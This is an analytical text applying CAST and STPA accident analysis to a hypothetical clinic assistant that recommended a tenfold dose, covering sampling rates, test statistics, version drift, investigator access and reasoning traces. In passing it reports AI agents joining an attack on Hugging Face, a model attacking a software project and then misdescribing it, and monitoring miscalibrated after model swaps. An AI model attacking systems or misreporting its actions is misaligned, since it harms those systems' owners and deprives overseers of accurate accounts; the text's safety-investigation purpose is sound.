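Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that most studies of changing behavior lack basic checks on their precision. Before reporting a change, researchers should compare two samples from the unchanged model to see how much difference chance alone produces. If they find no change, they should state how large a change they could have missed. Chen and colleagues did part of this by reporting how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again (2.8% for one model and 7.0%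 for the other).

Kaplan's method uses sets of up to 180 questions and reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. That would be useful for a large change like the one Kaplan reports from Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The API name had not changed, but in long conversations the ratio between harmful and helpful conduct had flipped. The clinic's errors are much rarer, so the clinic would need about 7,800 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6%.

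The probes also have to use the same settings as the product. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested traits such as self-interest and willingness to carry out harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved no worse after training on advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A clinic that runs its probes with reasoning on could therefore miss a serious change if its patients get replies without reasoning. However, Kaplan changed a small model deliberately, so a developer's ordinary update may not have the same effect.

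### When nobody can run the old model

Probe prompts can show when a model changed, but they can't restore the old version. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem with the main model involved, which was unreleased and used for research. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the attack. The encryption suggests that OpenAI still has the model. If so, an investigator could measure its behavior later if the company agreed.

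Until then, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but it would be a poor substitute because models can behave very differently in the same situation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did so in AISI's simulated supply-chain test.

Developers also retire models for reasons unrelated to misbehavior. Anthropic has had a policy of giving customers at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a public model, but a serious investigation could easily take longer. In November 2025 the company committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. It said that keeping them all available to customers would be much harder, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, since a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter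 takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

Preserved weights are not always enough to repeat a test. The 2025 faults were in Anthropic's routing and serving software, so reproducing them would require that software, its settings and the same type of hardware. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights also doesn't give outsiders a right to run old models, and it may not cover an early version that the company used only in tests.

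Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation want to go further than METR's proposal for access to the models. They would give a neutral body powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and legally require companies to cooperate after severe incidents. Companies currently choose whether to cooperate. For example, The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's agreement with METR continues past its initial period only if both sides agree. The published terms do not mention running the models.

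Developers' most common objection is that access could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends heavy redactions to a separate METR review of the speed of the company's research, arguing that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies develop AI faster. Access could also be unsafe, because a model that broke into one company might try to break into another if someone ran it again.

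These are stronger reasons for limiting what investigators publish than for preventing them from running a model. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, with the model cut off from the internet, and publish only the rates they measured. A statement that the model joined an attack in 90% of reruns would reveal very little about how the company trained it.

Companies might also stop inviting outsiders if their reports are embarrassing. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this possibility influenced some of their wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a reason to require access by law, since investigators would then have less reason to worry about being invited back.

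### What was the clinic told?

A CAST investigator should treat an unannounced change as a possible cause and ask why the clinic didn't know about it. The alias moved three days after the wrong dose, so that move can't have caused it, but an earlier one might have. Suppose the clinic tested the assistant in January, the alias moved in March, and the wrong dose went out in April. If the January snapshot is still available, the investigator can send it the context from the incident. If the January version makes no errors in 2,000 replies and the April version makes six, that would be reasonable evidence that the March change contributed.

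The clinic's managers would still have believed they were using a tested model. Their process model was correct in January but wrong from March, much as Shell's staff relied on tests of a catalyst whose composition had since changed. The investigator then has to find out why the managers did not learn of the change. The developer may have emailed a notice to someone who had left the clinic, or published it on a page that nobody there read. The contract may have allowed changes without notice. If a serving fault caused the change, the developer may not have known about it either, as Anthropic did not for much of August 2025, and the gap would then be in the developer's monitoring.

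Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to write safety analyses. The hazards they found include documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and governing instructions that change between runs. Their tool therefore fixes the model version and saves a record of each run, with the model name, temperature, seed and a *hash* of the instructions. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and editing the text almost certainly changes the code. The clinic could use one to confirm that a saved system prompt was the one in use on the day, but not to recover a prompt it had lost.

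A record like this can still name the wrong model, because the clinic's software may log the model it requested while the developer sends the request to a different one. The clinic should also save any version name returned with the reply, though that would not have revealed Anthropic's routing fault, which sent requests for the right model to the wrong servers.

The investigator should also ask why the clinic chose an alias. The choice may have seemed sensible, because an alias gives the clinic improvements without any work, and the developer's sample code may have used one. If the person who chose it knew that the model could change but the managers who approved the January test did not, the clinic had not shared that information internally, and a notice from the developer might not have reached the people who needed it.

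## What counts as the unsafe control action?

In the third part of a CAST analysis, the investigator must state what the assistant did that was unsafe. This could be the 50 mg reply that reached the patient or the 0.3% chance of such a reply. The choice matters because the investigator then asks why the assistant did it and which constraint would prevent it.

Leveson and Thomas write every unsafe control action in five parts. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller (the source) provides (the type) a brake command (the control action) during a normal takeoff (the context). The fifth part is a reference number that links the action to a hazard, which here is the aircraft slowing down when it is too late to abandon the takeoff safely.

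*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) formally defines a hazardous control action as $(S, T, CA, C)$, where $S$ is the controller, $T$ is "provided" or "not provided", $CA$ is the command and $C$ is the context. The combination must also cause one of the system's hazards. Thomas builds $C$ from variables, such as whether a train is moving and whether it is lined up with a platform. For each combination of values, the analyst records in a table whether opening the doors would be hazardous, but not how often the controller would open them.

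The word "context" has two meanings here. For a language model, it means the text the model received. In an unsafe control action, it means the actual state of the world that makes the action unsafe, called "conditions" here. Taking 50 mg is dangerous because the patient's right dose is 5 mg, whether or not the model received another drug's leaflet. The leaflet may only help explain the reply.

Leveson and Thomas warn against two related mistakes. One is replacing the conditions with the outcome, as in "the assistant recommends 50 mg, resulting in an overdose". The other is including the controller's belief, as in "the assistant recommends 50 mg when it mistakes the leaflet for the prescription". That wording assumes the cause before anyone has investigated it.

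### Five ways to write the same incident

The clinic's incident fits the form in at least five ways, and in each, the hazard is that patients receive dosing instructions above the safe amount.

| Wording | Source | Type | Control action | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Assistant | Provided | Instruction to take 50 mg | The right dose is 5 mg |
| Rate | Assistant | Provided in about 0.3% of draws | Instruction to take 50 mg | The right dose is 5 mg, and the model has received another drug's leaflet |
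| Missing check | Clinic's managers | Not provided | Check of the reply before it goes out | The reply gives a dose |
| Release | Developer | Provided | New model version, released or switched in behind the alias | The version gives tenfold doses at that rate, and the clinic sends replies straight to patients |
| Missed signs | Clinic's managers | Not provided, or provided too late | Order to suspend dosing replies | Patients or staff have already reported wrong doses |

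Leveson and Thomas don't say how to choose between wordings like these. Three proposed questions can help. They aren't an official part of CAST, but each has a basis in CAST or STPA.

- Could the named controller have acted otherwise? Leveson and Thomas describe control as making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, so a finding about someone who had no alternative would not lead anywhere.
- Can the investigator say why the action seemed right? This is the question Leveson asks about the operators at Moerdijk.
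- Does the wording yield a constraint that someone can enforce? Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it, so "brakes during a normal takeoff" becomes "must not brake during a normal takeoff".

| Wording | Could the controller have acted otherwise? | Can we say why it seemed right? | Can someone enforce the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Yes, and it usually did | Only if the error is common in that context | Yes, but the assistant can't do so alone |
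| Rate | No, other people set the rate | No, the rate has causes but no reasons | Only with a numerical limit and many draws |
| Missing check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Partly |
| Missed signs | Yes, if there were signs | Yes | Yes |

### Did the assistant have a reason?

A language model can be a controller in this kind of analysis. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists language-model agents as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and computer programs. The assistant could also have acted differently, since 1,994 of the 2,000 fresh replies the investigator collected did not contain the tenfold dose.

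The investigator would examine the assistant's reply even if the clinic objected that its assistant only gives information and the patient decides what to take. The unsafe control action would then be the patient's decision to swallow 50 mg, and the investigator would trace the patient's mistaken belief that this dose was right back to the assistant's recommendation. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing a command with feedback usually makes little difference, because analysts who miss a problem in one step find it in the next.

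The investigator's ability to say why the reply seemed right depends on the measured rate. If the assistant gives 50 mg in 97% of draws, but almost never without the leaflet, it resembles the Moerdijk operators, who acted reasonably on wrong information. If it gives 50 mg in only 0.3% of draws, the investigator can point only to the random draw, which isn't a reason, so the single-reply wording fails this test.

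Thomas would want the investigator to be very cautious about that conclusion. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, operators released hydrocarbons into the open air through a blowdown stack when they should have used a safer venting system. Supervisors had encouraged this shortcut because it made startups much faster and had worked many times. Someone who knew nothing about the refinery might think the operators had "flipped a coin" about whether to follow the procedure, but Thomas concludes that their behavior was predictable once the context was known.

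Similarly, he argues that if engineers assign a requirement any probability of being flawed other than 0% or 100%, the number reflects only that they don't yet know whether it is.

His argument applies to an average over many questions, which could hide a trigger, but not to a rate of 0.3% in one exact context, because knowing more about that context would not change the rate to 0% or 100%. The investigator should accept chance as the explanation only after resampling the exact context under the original conditions. The clinic did not log the second patient's context, so attributing that case to chance would be a guess.

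Even when an output was drawn by chance, the investigator can still answer some questions about it. Thomas points out that engineers can't design a controller to act safely if it lacks information about the conditions that matter. A train's door controller needs a signal showing whether the train is moving, and the assistant needs the patient's prescribed dose. If the clinic never included the prescription in the model's context, the assistant had to rely on general knowledge and whatever documents it received. That would help explain why "50 mg" had a realistic chance of appearing.

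Inverting the single-reply wording gives the clear constraint that the assistant must not tell a patient to take 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg. Adding this to the system prompt might lower the rate of such replies, but the assistant would still draw its replies at random. The clinic therefore has to enforce the constraint from outside the assistant, for example with software that blocks doses above the maximum.

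### Is the sampler a faulty actuator?

An investigator could also look for the fault inside the assistant. Leveson and Thomas recognize that a hazard can occur without any unsafe control action if something goes wrong between the controller and the process. In one of their examples, a hydraulic valve fails and applies the brakes even though the brake controller sent no command. By analogy, the model would be the controller, with 5 mg as its command, and the sampler would be the faulty valve that delivered 50 mg.

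Analysts don't usually divide a component this way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of how researchers apply STPA to systems with machine learning, found that every study it covered used a whole component as the smallest unit. That level of detail is enough for conventional parts, which engineers understand well, but the survey treats it as a gap for machine learning.

The analogy with a faulty valve is weak for an ordinary draw. The model produced a set of probabilities, not a command to say 5 mg, and the sampler used them as its designers intended. When the clinic set up the product, it also accepted some randomness by choosing a temperature or keeping the default.

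The analogy works much better for a real serving fault, such as the 2025 bug in Anthropic's software that sometimes dropped the most probable token. "Improperly executed" would then be accurate, and the investigator should look for the bug instead of attributing the reply to chance.

### What can a reasoning trace add?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. The trace looks like evidence from an interview. If it includes "the leaflet gives the usual dose as 50 mg", the investigator seems to have found the belief that led to the error.

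Such a sentence is useful as a clue. It names a part of the context that the investigator can remove or change. It also gives a new point from which to resample. Suppose the investigator generates thousands of new traces and finds the following:

| Trace | Share of draws | Wrong dose after such a trace | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the leaflet as if it were about the patient's drug | 0.3% | 97% | 0.29% |
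| Does not confuse the two drugs | 99.7% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The overall rate is still 0.3%, but the investigator now knows much more about how the error develops. About 97% of the wrong doses follow a trace that confuses the two drugs, and the wrong dose is no longer surprising once the model has written that confusion into its trace.

But the model samples the trace token by token, just as it samples the answer. In these figures, it confuses the drugs in only 0.3% of traces, so the chance event occurs in a sentence of the trace, before the model gives the dose. Nothing explains why the model wrote that sentence on this occasion. If 90% of traces confused the drugs, the investigator would have an explanation, because something in the context would be misleading the model almost every time.

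The sentence may also have had little effect on the dose. To check, the investigator can replace it with a correct one and generate 200 answers from that point. If the share of wrong doses falls from 97% to almost nothing, the sentence affected the dose. If the share stays near 97%, the cause is something else in the context or the rest of the trace.

The assistant's later explanation of why it recommended 50 mg is much weaker evidence than the accounts of the operators at Moerdijk, who could remember what they had believed. The assistant would generate its explanation from the transcript, and sampling again might give a different one. Mythos 5's answers about its attempted attack on a software project were also a poor guide to what it did.

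Investigators outside the clinic may not see the trace. Ezell and colleagues note that current incident databases are voluntary and usually leave out an agent's chain of thought, which may contain sensitive information.

### Why a rate makes a poor control action

The assistant sent one instruction to one patient. The rate wording, "sends tenfold doses in 0.3% of draws", contains the most information, but it describes how the assistant would behave over many attempts, most of which never took place, rather than something it did.

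It also names the wrong controller, because the assistant can't choose to lower its own rate. The developer can retrain the model, and the clinic can change the temperature, the system prompt or the documents it supplies.

Asking why 0.3% seemed right to the assistant makes no sense either. The leaflet and the sampling settings explain why the rate is 0.3%, but they are causes of the rate, not the assistant's reasons for choosing it. The question does make sense for the managers, who may have believed the rate was far lower.

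Inverting this wording produces a constraint such as "the assistant must not give tenfold doses in more than 0.01% of replies". A developer or operator could test this before release by sampling enough replies. But during use, nobody can tell from a single reply that the assistant has broken the constraint, so software can't enforce it by blocking the reply that breaks it.

### The people who could have acted

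The unsafe control action is easiest to investigate when it is worded as the managers' decision to send replies without a check, because they could have required one and can explain why they did not. Perhaps they read 200 test replies, found no tenfold doses and concluded that the assistant was safe. By the rule of three, that test was consistent with a rate as high as 1.5%, or 600 wrong doses a month. The managers probably never made this calculation, and the investigator can ask whether anyone advised them to.

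The conditions have to be specific. "The managers let replies go out unchecked" is too broad, because replies about opening hours don't need a pharmacist's check. "The managers did not require a check when the reply gave a dose" leads to a constraint the clinic can enforce. Its software can hold back any dosing reply that has no recorded check.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) offers a precedent for treating a model change as an unsafe control action. The paper applies STPA to an app that uses a language model to recommend hiking trails, and it treats the model as an unreliable component that may ignore instructions or make things up. The control action it examines is the staff's decision to change the model or its prompts. That decision becomes unsafe if the staff upgrade without a thorough analysis, which they might do, for example,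 because they are overconfident in the new version's improvements.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, "model swap discontinuity", in its study of a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behavior can change suddenly while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old version.

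In the trail app, the people who change the model work on the product. The clinic's model comes from a separate company, which may not know that anyone uses it for dosing. The investigator would need that company's help to find out why the release seemed right. Perhaps the new version did better on thousands of general tests, none of which included a case with two drugs and one leaflet.

The release wording also has to fit the facts. A switch contributed to the loss only if it came before the wrong dose and made the error more likely. Otherwise, the investigator should consider the original release.

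Forbidding the developer to release any version that can recommend a tenfold dose would rule out practically every language model. Requiring the developer to notify operators before switching versions is enforceable, but it would only help a clinic that tests the new version.

The missed-signs wording requires evidence that the signs existed before the loss, because after an incident an investigator can easily find an old complaint that now looks like a warning. Suppose three patients had reported wrong doses over the previous four months. Each time, an engineer resent the patient's question twice, got 5 mg both times and closed the complaint.

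At an error rate of 0.3%, there is a 99.4% chance that two retries will both avoid the error, and about a 98% chance that all six will. The engineer mistakenly treated each report as a single failure that had gone away, which would have seemed reasonable to someone who expected software to repeat its errors. A suitable constraint might require the clinic to suspend dosing replies within an hour of confirming a tenfold dose, whether or not anyone can reproduce it.

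If no patient had complained, it would be false to say that the managers ignored signs. The investigator should instead record the missing feedback as a flaw in the control structure.

An analysis that defines the unsafe control action as something people do still needs to include the assistant's individual reply. Sending dosing replies without a check is dangerous only because the assistant can give a wrong dose. An analysis that left out the assistant's action would attribute the hazard to the managers without showing how their decision could lead to it.

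### A precedent: the care-management algorithm

CAST investigators have already dealt with an algorithm whose fault was visible only across many people. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), Matt Walsh and David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute reviewed 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They identified seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards and concluded that none were specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions might be.

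They then applied CAST to one of the cases. A health system had a program for patients with complex medical needs, but it was too expensive to offer to everyone. An algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile joined the program automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to a doctor for evaluation.

The developers had used future costs as a stand-in for medical need and trained the algorithm to predict them from past insurance claims. Some groups use fewer essential medical services than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are. A later analysis found that Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. This suggested that the program had left out other Black patients who needed it.

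Walsh and Schulker describe each controller's "role in loss" and then ask why it behaved that way.

| Controller | Role in the loss | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how the model worked and got no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
| Engineers | Chose that stand-in | They had limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure and no feedback |
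| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the program | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the program | The model assigned patients automatically, and the doctors trusted it and had a similar bias |

The algorithm's entry describes a pattern across patients. One patient's low score would probably not have attracted attention, and the disparity appeared only when analysts compared groups. This supports considering more than one output when deciding what a system did wrong. The example also shows how one analysis can include both an algorithm's actions and those of the people responsible for it, with a separate explanation for each.

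Walsh and Schulker did not need a rate or a threshold to describe the pattern. They wrote that the algorithm did not assign patients to the program when they had complex needs.

With fixed cut-offs, the algorithm presumably gave the same result every time it received the same patient's data. Its errors varied between patients because their records differed. The investigators could therefore explain the error for every affected patient by showing that the algorithm was predicting the wrong thing. The clinic's assistant can answer the same patient's question with a right dose on one draw and a wrong one on another, so the case is not a precedent for explaining why a particular draw was wrong.

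As of October 2026, there seems to be no published CAST analysis of an incident caused by a sampled output. Barroso (2026) reports in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* that Google has used CAST on major incidents for three years. In his example, Google Maps showed users incorrect data, but his summary does not attribute the data to a language model.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent with little adaptation. They had more trouble with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which studies how ordinary variations in a system's work can combine to cause harm. FRAM assumes that technology varies little, and they had to override that assumption for AI agents.

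Success with STPA doesn't settle the question for CAST, because an analyst using STPA never has to explain why a controller did something on a particular day. An analyst using CAST does, and that is hard to explain when the action depended on a random draw.

### Does every model act unsafely?

There is a serious objection to putting rates into the definition of an unsafe control action. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Suppose "500 mg" has a score of −10 in the clinic's example, compared with 8 for "5 mg". At temperature 1, its probability is about

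$$e^{-10-8} = e^{-18} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or one in 66 million. Software that discards unlikely tokens can reduce this to zero, but the same token may be likely enough to survive in another context. If an assistant acts unsafely whenever it has some chance of recommending a dangerous dose, almost every deployment is unsafe. To avoid that conclusion, the investigator needs a threshold.

Any threshold would cause problems. If the limit were 0.2%, the investigator could not say whether the assistant had acted unsafely, because the 95% interval from the 2,000 draws runs from 0.11% to 0.65%. If the limit were 0.1%, questions with another drug's leaflet would exceed it at 0.3%, while the rest would pass at 0.09%, even though they would produce about 35 of the clinic's 38 expected wrong doses each month. An investigator who chose the limit after the incident could also set it to get whichever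 finding the clinic or the patient's lawyer wanted.

This kind of analysis can include numerical limits. Leveson and Thomas say that the brake controller acts unsafely if it brakes more than a certain number of seconds after touchdown, and leave the number for engineers to fill in. But engineers can tell from one landing that the controller braked too late, whereas they would need many replies to tell that an assistant's rate is above 0.1%.

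Leveson and Thomas's worst-case rule lets the analyst avoid the threshold. Applied to a language model, the rule means that if the model can recommend a tenfold dose, the analyst should assume that it will, so the entry for the assistant needs no rate. A rate is even less necessary in a CAST analysis, because the reply has already reached a patient and the analyst does not need to show that it was possible.

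The rate then belongs in the process models of the people who oversee the assistant. Carlucci and colleagues treat their coding agent as both a controller and a controlled process, and the clinic's assistant has the same two roles. As a controller, it gives a patient an instruction that is unsafe however rarely it occurs. As a process that the clinic controls, it has an error rate, which the managers can be right or wrong about. This fits Leveson and Thomas's account, in which process models can include beliefs about a process's capabilities and future behavior.

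This reply is weak because it doesn't distinguish a rare fault from a common one. Suppose two clinics each use an assistant to answer 40,000 dosing questions a month. One assistant gives a tenfold dose 30% of the time, or 12,000 times a month. The other does so once in a billion replies, or about once in 2,000 years. Both assistants get the same entry under the worst-case rule, but anyone deciding which clinic to close tonight would need the rates.

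Because a language model can write almost anything, the rule could also produce an endless list unless analysts group similar errors. For example, the single entry "recommends more than the safe dose" covers 50 mg, 500 mg and "ten tablets". Analysts still have to decide which group to examine first.

The worst-case rule is still the better way to decide what counts as the assistant's unsafe action, because it includes any action that can lead to a hazard, however rarely it does. Rates are needed to decide how much control that hazard requires. If they were also used to decide which actions count as unsafe, a company could remove a dangerous action from the analysis by reporting a low enough rate.

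The threshold remains, however. Suppose the managers knew the rate was 0.3% and decided to send replies unchecked anyway. Their process model was accurate, so the investigator can't explain the decision as a mistaken belief about the rate. Leveson and Thomas have another category for this, an *inadequate control algorithm*, a flaw in how a controller chooses its actions. For people, it covers decision-making, including the procedures and experience that influence it.

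The investigator should ask how these managers decided that 0.3% was acceptable. To criticize them, the investigator also has to judge whether it was acceptable for this use. The investigator can't get that judgment from any definition of an unsafe control action, because it depends on how badly a wrong dose could hurt someone, how many people would receive one and what a check would cost.

The clinic should therefore set a limit before it starts using the assistant and make someone responsible for it. If the managers had accepted one tenfold dose in 100,000 replies, for example, they would have accepted about five a year. An investigator could ask who agreed to that limit, whether the patients knew about it and how the clinic would have noticed that the true rate was 300 times higher.

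## What should the investigation recommend, and how can a fix be shown to work?

In the fifth part of a CAST analysis, the investigator recommends changes. Some would make the clinic's assistant less likely to write a tenfold dose. Others would stop a wrong dose from reaching a patient, or show the managers how often the assistant writes one.

### What each remedy changes

| Recommendation | Effect | Cost | What can still go wrong |
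|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | Cuts the chance of "50 mg" from 0.3% to about 0.001% in the incident's context | Almost nothing, though replies vary less | Errors become more common wherever the wrong dose has the higher score |
| Rewrite the system prompt, or add the patient's prescription to the context | Lowers the rate by an amount that only testing can establish | A few days' work and slightly longer requests | Any single reply can still be wrong |
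| Retrain the model | Can lower the rate for every operator | Only the developer can do it, and other behavior may change | Any single reply can still be wrong |
| Check doses with software outside the model | Holds back replies above the drug's limit | Staff must maintain the limits, and the software will block some correct replies | Wrong doses below the limit, or in wording the software can't read |
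| Have a pharmacist approve every dosing reply | Catches errors that no simple rule can | About 670 hours a month at one minute per reply | A tired or trusting reader misses errors |
| Count wrong doses and stop the service at a stated level | Tells managers when other controls are not working | Staff time, and a telephone line for when the assistant is off | Patients may come to harm before the count reaches that level |

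For an agent, the equivalent of the pharmacist's approval is a person's confirmation before any irreversible act, such as deleting files or publishing code. That person has to be able to refuse. In AISI's simulated test, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra always received an automatic message to proceed.

CAST doesn't rank these remedies. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that no algorithm can choose among recommendations, and suggests favoring those that would prevent the most future accidents. Her 2026 paper divides causes into events, the conditions that led directly to them, and systemic factors such as poor feedback or complacency. Events are usually unique to one accident, while systemic factors contribute to many, which is a reason to look beyond the error rate. The draw that produced "50 mg" is an event, but the managers' lack of feedback is a systemic factor that could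 let through a wrong dose of any drug.

An investigation using CAST would therefore recommend outside checks and better feedback rather than only a lower error rate. If a new prompt cuts the rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, the clinic still has no way to stop the next wrong dose. The Moerdijk plant had a similar gap, because its automatic control system did not stop the process when temperature and pressure reached unsafe levels. Lowering the error rate is still worthwhile because checks can miss errors.

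Walsh and Schulker recommended training the care-management algorithm to predict a better measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and involving medical experts in its design. They also wanted the health system to publish anonymized results so that doctors and patients could see how the algorithm treated different groups. Finally, they recommended exploring other ways to divide the work between doctors and the algorithm, such as having the algorithm audit doctors' decisions.

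### Why a clean rerun proves little

Suppose an engineer rewrites the prompt, sends the incident's question once and gets the correct answer, 5 mg. With a failure rate of 0.3%, this would happen 99.7% of the time even if the new prompt had no effect. An ineffective prompt would also pass a test of 100 replies 74% of the time, as calculated earlier.

A better test compares many replies from before the change with many from after it. The investigator already has six errors in 2,000 replies from the old prompt. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of dividing the errors at least as unevenly as observed, in either direction, if the change had no effect.

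| Errors in 2,000 before | Errors in 2,000 after | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | about 0.03 |
| 6 | 1 | about 0.12 |
| 6 | 2 | about 0.29 |

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so a single error in the second batch is enough to miss that standard. But one error is a typical result for a prompt that has cut the error rate by five sixths, so the test is too small to show whether the new prompt worked or failed.

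The investigator can calculate the necessary size in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 0.05 level, each side needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

draws. The 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

| True rate after the change, from 0.3% before | Draws needed on each side |
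|---|---|
| 0.15% | about 15,600 |
| 0.03% | about 3,500 |
| 0% | about 2,600 |

Even if a repair eliminated every error, comparing 2,000 new draws without the repair to 2,000 with it would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 55% of the time, because the unrepaired batch often contains fewer than six errors. The investigator should draw both batches from the same model snapshot over the same days, in mixed order, so that a change by the developer isn't mistaken for a successful repair.

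A statistically significant improvement may still be inadequate. Finding no errors in 2,000 replies is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.15%, which would mean 60 wrong doses a month if it applied to all 40,000 dosing questions. If the managers had set a limit of one error in 100,000 replies, they would need about 300,000 error-free replies to support a claim that the model met it.

Dose-checking software is easier to test. Once it has read "50 mg" correctly, it will always find that 50 is more than 10. Reading the dose is the uncertain step, so engineers should test that step on many wordings, including "ten tablets" and doses written in micrograms.

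### A fix fitted to one question

The quickest repair would be to add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to recommend 50 mg of this drug. That might eliminate the error on the incident's question but barely affect errors on other questions. In the figures used earlier, questions without another drug's leaflet produced 35 of the 38 expected wrong doses each month. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compare this kind of repair to a game of "whack a mole", in which people fix symptoms but not the process that produced them.

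The investigator should therefore test the change on reworded versions of the question, on other drugs, and on a random sample of patients' real questions. The person who wrote the new prompt should not see these test questions beforehand. The right answer to some of them should be 50 mg, because the new line might make the assistant withhold that dose of another drug when it is correct.

Retesting only the questions that went wrong is also misleading. Suppose six of 2,000 different questions each produced one error, and the error rate is 0.3% on every question. If the engineer changes nothing and sends those six once more each, there is a 98% chance that none will produce an error.

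This can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old and new models each get a fixed 10% of questions wrong, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. On a test made only from the old model's errors, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, even though they are equally accurate overall.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for harmful behavior in a deployed product. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice.

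OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three comparisons between an updated model and older ones. OpenAI estimated how often replies in real traffic fell short of its standards, compared with the August 15 version. It also ran both versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and graded the replies automatically. Finally, clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

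| Area | Fall in substandard replies, real traffic | Replies meeting the standard, difficult conversations | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% (507 replies) |

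All three measurements point to an improvement, and chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 conversations. The size of the improvement for users is much less certain. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI gives neither the starting rates nor confidence intervals for real traffic. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about 0.01% of messages. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives when detecting them.

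OpenAI also changed other parts of the product at around the same time. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could send individual sensitive messages to a different model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The figures for real traffic can't separate the new model's effect from those of these safeguards. An investigator would need to know which change helped before letting anyone remove one.

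The tests on difficult conversations compare the two model versions more directly, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models handled poorly, which may exaggerate the improvement. For psychosis and mania, substandard replies fell by 89% on the difficult conversations, from 73% to 8%, and by 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the falls were 94% and about 80%. For self-harm, the falls were similar, at 61% and 65%. The conversations and grading may also have differed between the tests and real traffic, so the choice of cases is only one possible reason for the gaps.

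The clinicians' ratings don't isolate the effect of the October update either, because the update didn't replace GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgments, so part of the measured rate depends on who did the rating. This should be less of a problem for a tenfold dose, which is much easier to define.

OpenAI also tested for side effects. On about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. An operator whose product gives medical facts would need to know about these changes before accepting the update, whatever caused them.

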